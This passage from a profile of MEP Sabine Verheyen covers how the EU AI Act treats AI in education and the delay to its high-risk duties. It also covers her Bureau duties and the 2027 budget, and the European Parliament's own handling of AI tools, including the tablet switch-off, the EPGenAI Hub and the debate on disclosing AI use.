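| Emotion recognition in schools | Not mentioned | Duty to inform the people concerned | Ban, except for medical or safety reasons |
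| Deepfakes | Label on all of them, strict limits in elections | Duty to disclose, with exceptions | Duty to disclose, lighter for obvious art and satire; generators must also mark their output |
| AI-written news | Label | No rule | Label on texts of public interest, except after human review or under editorial control, if someone bears editorial responsibility |

The final law comes closest to the resolution on high-risk AI in education and on deepfakes, but the Commission's draft already contained the main rule on each. The law also regulates particular uses of AI in education rather than the whole sector, as the Civil Liberties committee had suggested.

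The exam-monitoring rule is more likely to reflect CULT's influence. Agence Europe's *Report on opinion of Marcel Kolaja on artificial intelligence adopted* (2022) records that the committee adopted its opinion on the AI Act on 15 June 2022, by 24 votes to none. The committee asked for a longer list of high-risk uses in education, including systems that watch students during tests to detect cheating. The final law covers such systems, which the Commission's draft had not mentioned. Verheyen chaired the committee, but that does not make her responsible for the change. Kolaja, a Czech member of the Greens, wrote the opinion, and two other committees led Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

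The ban on emotion recognition has applied since February 2025. It covers software that infers from a pupil's face or voice whether the child is bored or anxious, but not cameras that recognise pupils at the door and record when they arrive, the kind of use the resolution was meant to stop.

The AI Act leaves recommendation algorithms largely to the Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their suggestions. The largest platforms must also offer a version that does not use a profile of the user. But that law covers platforms that distribute what their users upload, so it mostly does not apply to streaming services that select their own films. The demand in paragraph 80, the one closest to Verheyen's earlier work, therefore remains largely unmet. The AI Act's rule on AI-written news is also looser than the label Parliament had wanted,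 and its exception for editorial control resembles the one in the Media Freedom Act.

For the history exam, the AI Act replaces the resolution's undefined "full human supervision" with a set of tasks. The company must test the marking system for accuracy, check its training data, keep technical records and design it so that a teacher can understand its limits and override it. The school must have trained staff oversee the system and tell pupils that it is being used. These duties are more precise than anything in the resolution, but weaker in one respect, because they do not require a teacher to take the final decision on each mark. A system that only checks afterwards whether a teacher has marked consistently can fall outside the high-risk category.

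### The delay

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In March 2026 the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees backed a postponement by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, because key technical standards might not be ready in time (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). The plenary adopted the negotiated text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The text postpones the duties for stand-alone systems, including those that mark exams, to 2 December 2027. Pupils sitting their finals in summer 2027 will not have the protection of these duties, though data protection law already applies to them.

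It is reasonable to wait for standards, because they turn a phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" into a test that a product can pass or fail. Without them, a small software company has to guess whether its product complies. But schools can keep buying marking systems in the meantime, so the delay puts the risk on pupils. Parliament's summary of the June text gives no new date for the duty to disclose deepfakes, which was also due in August 2026.

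Verheyen's own group wanted the delay. The EPP Group's *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* (2026) quotes the group's negotiator, the Swedish MEP Arba Kokalari, as wanting "to give companies more time". Five years earlier, the group promoted Verheyen's report with a headline calling regulated AI the future of education. These positions are compatible if the rules do take effect in 2027, and Kokalari's words don't show what Verheyen thinks.

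### Her statements since 2023

Verheyen's documented remarks on AI from these years are few and general. Looking back on the resolution in the committee's 2024 activity report, she wrote that AI could bring several benefits but that "careful monitoring of potential risks is essential". She saw the question as how to make the best use of AI while complying with fundamental rights law.

Generative AI systems are trained on huge numbers of texts, pictures and songs, many of them under copyright. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive allows companies to copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out. People disagree about whether that exception is appropriate for training systems that then compete with the authors whose works were copied.

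On 10 March 2026 Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on copyright and generative AI. The rapporteur was Axel Voss, like Verheyen a Christian Democrat from North Rhine-Westphalia. *European Parliament report on copyright and generative AI* (2026), published by the museum network NEMO, reports that MEPs found Article 4 unclear and asked for standardised ways to opt out, with a central European register. According to the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, they proposed that the EU's intellectual property office manage the register. They also asked the Commission to examine whether there is a feasible way to pay authors for past uses of their work.

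Verheyen took a limited part. She co-signed amendments with Voss and the Romanian MEP Daniel Buda, including one that adds a reference to Parliament's own study of generative AI and copyright (European Parliament, 2026). Her signature is evidence that she supported those changes, but not that she drafted them.

The new resolution also differs in emphasis from the one she steered in 2021. The earlier text stressed copyright exceptions for content used as input data, notably in education and research, and suggested considering legal protection for works created by AI, although it also asked the Commission to clarify the conditions for using protected works. Few artists had seen a machine imitate their style on request in 2021, but by 2026 the main concerns were payment and the right to refuse the use of their work.

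As Vice-President, Verheyen has shared responsibility for AI with her colleague Martin Hojsík, but the post gives her no part in drafting AI law. Her public record since 2023 contains little on deepfakes or generative AI in the classroom, and no known statement of hers addresses the risks from much more advanced AI, such as people losing control of it. She may have discussed these subjects in committee or in the regional press.

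## First Vice-President since 2024: budget, communication and Parliament's own use of AI

Verheyen stood for re-election in June 2024 in second place on the CDU's list in North Rhine-Westphalia, according to the Bundeswahlleiterin's official results (*Elected candidates 'V'*). Her seat was fairly safe, since Axel Voss won one from fifth place on the same list.

MEPs elect a President, 14 Vice-Presidents and five Quaestors after each European election and again halfway through the five-year term. These 20 people form the Bureau. The Quaestors handle practical matters such as MEPs' offices and transport. On 16 July 2024, 701 MEPs voted by secret paper ballot on 17 candidates for Vice-President. Verheyen needed 333 of the 665 valid votes and received 604 (European Parliament, *Parliament's new Bureau elected*, 2024).

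Vice-Presidents rank by the round in which they were elected, then by the number of votes they received. Verheyen became First Vice-President because she finished ahead of Ewa Kopacz, a Polish member of the EPP Group, who had 572 votes. MEPs could support several candidates on one ballot and chose more than nine on average, so the two were not direct rivals.

The political groups try to share the Vice-President posts roughly in proportion to their sizes, and they usually support each other's candidates. That explains much of her result, since the EPP Group had only 188 seats, but not why she did better than the group's other two candidates. Because the ballot was secret, there is no way to tell where the extra votes came from. According to Agence Europe's *‘cordon sanitaire’ prevents ‘Patriots for Europe’ and ‘Europe of Sovereign Nations’ groups*, the pro-European groups did not extend this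 support to three far-right candidates, none of whom won a post.

In a statement that IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted, Verheyen called the vice-presidency a service to citizens, Parliament and its members. She said majorities had changed since 2019 and that it was more necessary than ever to defend the institution and democracy. She followed Rainer Wieland, another German Christian Democrat, who had been a Vice-President for 15 years.

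### One vote among fifteen

The Bureau draws up the first draft of Parliament's own budget and decides on staff, administration and organisation. It does not decide Parliament's position on laws. The President and the 14 Vice-Presidents vote in the Bureau, while the Quaestors only advise. The First Vice-President's vote counts the same as any other Vice-President's. Any Vice-President can chair a plenary debate or represent Parliament when the President cannot.

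The rank matters most if the presidency falls vacant. When President David Sassoli died in January 2022, the First Vice-President, Roberta Metsola, took over his duties for a week until MEPs elected her as his successor. Otherwise Verheyen's influence depends on the duties that Metsola has given her. The European Parliament's *Allocation of responsibilities to the members of the Bureau* (2024), a notice dated 16 September, lists these:

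| Duty | Shared with | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Javi López (S&D, Spain) | Parliament's spending on MEPs, staff, buildings and technology |
| Artificial intelligence | Martin Hojsík (Renew, Slovakia) | No further description in the notice |
| European political parties and foundations | Javi López | Cross-border party federations and their think tanks, which receive EU money |
| LUX Award | – | A film prize that MEPs and the public decide together |
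| Relations with the Luxembourg authorities | – | Parliament's offices there, one of its three places of work |
| Working group on communication, outreach and research | Pina Picierno (S&D, Italy), as vice-chair | Verheyen chairs the group |

She also belongs to the working group on buildings and services, led by the Latvian Roberts Zīle. She is not in the group on digital transformation and cybersecurity, which the Danish Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose chairs and which includes Hojsík, so her AI duty does not put her in charge of Parliament's computer systems. A speaker biography published by NEMO in 2024 lists her in a Bureau working group on artificial intelligence, but the September notice mentions no such group.

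The same biography credits her with overseeing Parliament's communication strategy. Communication cost €137 million in 2024, or 5.8% of Parliament's budget, according to the European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026), the resolution in which MEPs approved that year's accounts. Subsidies for visitor groups took 17% of this. Parliament's 14 "Europa Experience" centres, exhibitions where the public can learn about the EU, attracted 957,209 visitors. More than half of them went to Strasbourg and Berlin, while Copenhagen had 18,182. MEPs asked for a thorough evaluation to guide any further expansion. Verheyen became chair of the working group only in September 2024, so she had little to do with these results, but what to do about the weaker centres falls within her group's subject.

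### The budget for 2027

The Secretary-General, who heads Parliament's administration, proposed a budget of €2,665,474,853 for 2027. That was €60.6 million, or 2.33%, more than in 2026, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Estimates of revenue and expenditure for the financial year 2027*. The Bureau drew up its preliminary draft on 9 March 2026. On 15 April it agreed with the Budgets Committee, which prepares the next draft, on a 1.98% increase, to €2,656,435,753 (European Parliament (2026)). The plenary approved the estimates by 401 votes to 116, with 68 abstentions.

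The agreed total is about €9 million, or a third of one percent, below the Secretary-General's figure. The original proposal raised spending on existing obligations by 2.01% and other spending by 2.89%, so Parliament could make a small cut without reducing spending on those obligations.

It also had a reason to show restraint. The EU's seven-year budget caps the institutions' total administrative spending, and forecasts for 2027 put that spending above the cap. The Council had opposed a Commission proposal to raise the cap. MEPs regretted this and insisted that the EU should use its special budget instruments, which can cover such gaps, only in exceptional cases. It would have been awkward for them to insist on this while asking for a much larger budget of their own.

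Verheyen does not appear to have explained the figure in public. As one of the two Vice-Presidents for the budget, she probably took part in the talks, but the adopted text names only the Bureau, and it is not clear whether she wanted more or less than 1.98%.

Parliament's administration found that Identity and Democracy, a far-right group that dissolved in 2024, had wrongly spent at least €4.3 million of its public funding over the previous five years. The European Public Prosecutor's Office announced an investigation in July 2025, and the Bureau is waiting for the outcome before trying to recover any of the money.

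One reason to wait is that prosecutors can establish facts that an administration cannot. But delay may make recovery harder, and Parliament cannot deduct the debt from new subsidies because a dissolved group receives none. In April 2026 MEPs asked for protective measures in the meantime and warned against using criminal proceedings as a general justification for inaction. The Vice-Presidents for the budget attended a public hearing on the 2024 accounts in December 2025, but the resolution does not record what Verheyen or López said there.

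### Her committee seats

Verheyen still does the ordinary work of an MEP. Her full seat is on the Constitutional Affairs committee, which deals with electoral law and Parliament's rules of procedure. She is a substitute in CULT, and the EPP Group also lists her as a substitute in the Internal Market committee and a member of the group's bureau. In February 2026 she spoke in plenary debates on European competitiveness and on Spain's plan to give many irregular migrants legal status.

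The seat on the Constitutional Affairs Committee could become important for AI. If Parliament wants binding rules on how MEPs themselves use AI, that committee may have to write them.

### From staff guidelines to a switch-off

The Bureau set out its position on AI on 11 March 2024, four months before Verheyen joined. AI was to help MEPs fulfil their mandates and help the administration improve its services. In *AI generative software*, a request for access to documents, Nielsen (2024) quoted the Bureau's minutes and asked whether "empowering Members" extended to drafting laws and amendments. Parliament sent two internal notes, one on governance and one on guidelines for responsible use. It added that it did not yet have the roadmap mentioned in the minutes.

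The April 2024 rules for staff also predate Verheyen's time in the Bureau. Staff must label work they produced with the help of AI and may not enter sensitive information into public AI tools.

The administration went further in February 2026, when its technical support desk told MEPs by email that it had disabled the built-in AI features on their work tablets, according to the Politico report excerpted in beSpacific's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*. The IT department could not guarantee the security of the data, because some features send it to outside servers even for tasks the device could do itself. An MEP who uses such a feature to summarise a confidential draft may not realise that the text is being sent outside Parliament.

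The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) lists writing assistants, virtual assistants and summaries of texts and web pages among the disabled features. The email also advised MEPs to check the AI settings on their private phones. The measure removed the risk of sharing data by accident, which is probably easier for an IT department to deal with than deliberate sharing. It was not a general ban on AI, and someone could still paste a draft into a public chatbot.

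Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* calls the switch-off temporary. The press accounts attribute the decision to the IT department and mention neither a Bureau vote nor any comment from Verheyen.

### A chatbot for Parliament

Two months later, in the resolution on the 2024 accounts, the plenary raised concerns about confidentiality and the dominance of AI companies from outside the EU. It asked the administration to give members and staff AI tools that run on Parliament's own infrastructure, and to be fully transparent about any use of AI in Parliament's decisions and procedures.

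By July 2026 the administration was testing a platform called EPGenAI Hub. The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI* reports that about 2,100 people, roughly 20% of Parliament's staff, were using AI every day, and that the platform's rollout could begin in September. Its progress since then is unclear.

Users of the Hub choose a model according to how sensitive the task is. Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, run inside Parliament's own systems. More powerful services, including ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, run outside them. A parliamentary assistant comparing two versions of a confidential trilogue text, for example, can keep it on Parliament's systems by using an internal model, but an external one may do the job better, and the assistant has to decide whether the difference is worth the risk. The Hub is safer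 than uncontrolled public apps, but it still relies on hundreds of people making that choice correctly, and it only partly meets the plenary's request for tools on Parliament's own infrastructure.

Most of the models are American, which makes Parliament dependent on American companies. Once Parliament has a copy of Llama on its own servers, Meta cannot read what staff type into it or switch it off remotely, but Parliament would still depend on Meta for a newer version. With an external service, Parliament depends on the provider every day, and an American company must obey American law even when its servers are in Europe. The press service said that the selection of models was under review and that European models were becoming available through cloud providers under contract to the Commission. Switching to them would reduce the dependence, though perhaps with some loss of quality.

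The reports on the Hub do not mention Verheyen. Her duties include AI, so she may well have discussed the Hub in the Bureau, but there is no public evidence that she proposed it, approved it or opposed the use of American models. Her known public remarks as Vice-President are mostly on other subjects, such as her August 2025 statement on the Media Freedom Act.

### Should MEPs disclose their use of AI?

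The staff labelling rule does not apply to MEPs, who may table an amendment or give a speech written by a chatbot without telling anyone. In the summer of 2026 several committee chairs complained that chatbot use had led to a surge in amendments to translate, recognisable machine prose and references to laws that do not exist. They asked the Secretary-General for guidelines and were told that the Constitutional Affairs committee might have to write them instead, because they would require a change to Parliament's rules.

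Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, said that MEPs "must lead by example". TechRadar's *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* also quotes Barry Andrews, an Irish liberal. He understood why busy colleagues used AI but regarded drafting questions, speeches and amendments as "core democratic functions".

Andrews had already tried to write rules for his own party's MEPs. His draft puts voting decisions, speeches and letters to constituents on a list of restricted uses, and summaries of public documents on a list of acceptable ones, according to The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEP proposes AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026). The line between the two is hard to hold. Parliamentary questions are on the restricted list, yet the same paper allows AI to "assist" in drafting them. (Andrews wrote the paper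 with the help of AI.)

The best argument for disclosure is that voters and other MEPs have an interest in knowing whether a politician has thought about a proposal. But politicians have always read out speeches written by assistants without crediting them, and nobody can reliably prove that a text came from a machine. If most offices use AI for something, readers will also learn very little from a label on every document. A duty to check each legal reference before tabling an amendment would address the invented laws more directly, whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

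The 2021 resolution that Verheyen steered demanded full human supervision when AI affects a pupil's future. MEPs vote on every amendment, so people still make the final decision in Parliament, but they can vote on a text that none of them has read closely. Verheyen sits on both the Bureau and the committee that may have to settle the matter. She does not appear to have said publicly which rule she would support.

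### The vote in January 2027

Her term as Vice-President ends in January 2027, when MEPs elect the Bureau for the second half of the parliamentary term. In November 2026 they elected Tilly Metz, a Green from Luxembourg, to replace Nicolae Ștefănuță, who had become co-chair of his group (The Brussels Times, *Greens MEP secures vice-president role with majority in EU Parliament*, 2026). Metz, too, serves only for the rest of the current term.

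The EPP Group elected its new leadership team under Manfred Weber in October. As of early December, neither the group nor Verheyen appears to have announced whether she will stand for Vice-President again. A political group or one twentieth of all MEPs (36 of 720) can nominate a candidate.

Wieland's 15 years in the post show that a German Christian Democrat can keep it for several terms. But the groups consider the result of the President's election when they share out the other posts, so Verheyen's chances depend partly on who wins that vote. Even if MEPs re-elect her, she will remain First Vice-President only if she again finishes ahead of the other candidates. If they don't re-elect her, she can stay in Parliament until the 2029 European election, though committee seats also come up for renewal in January.
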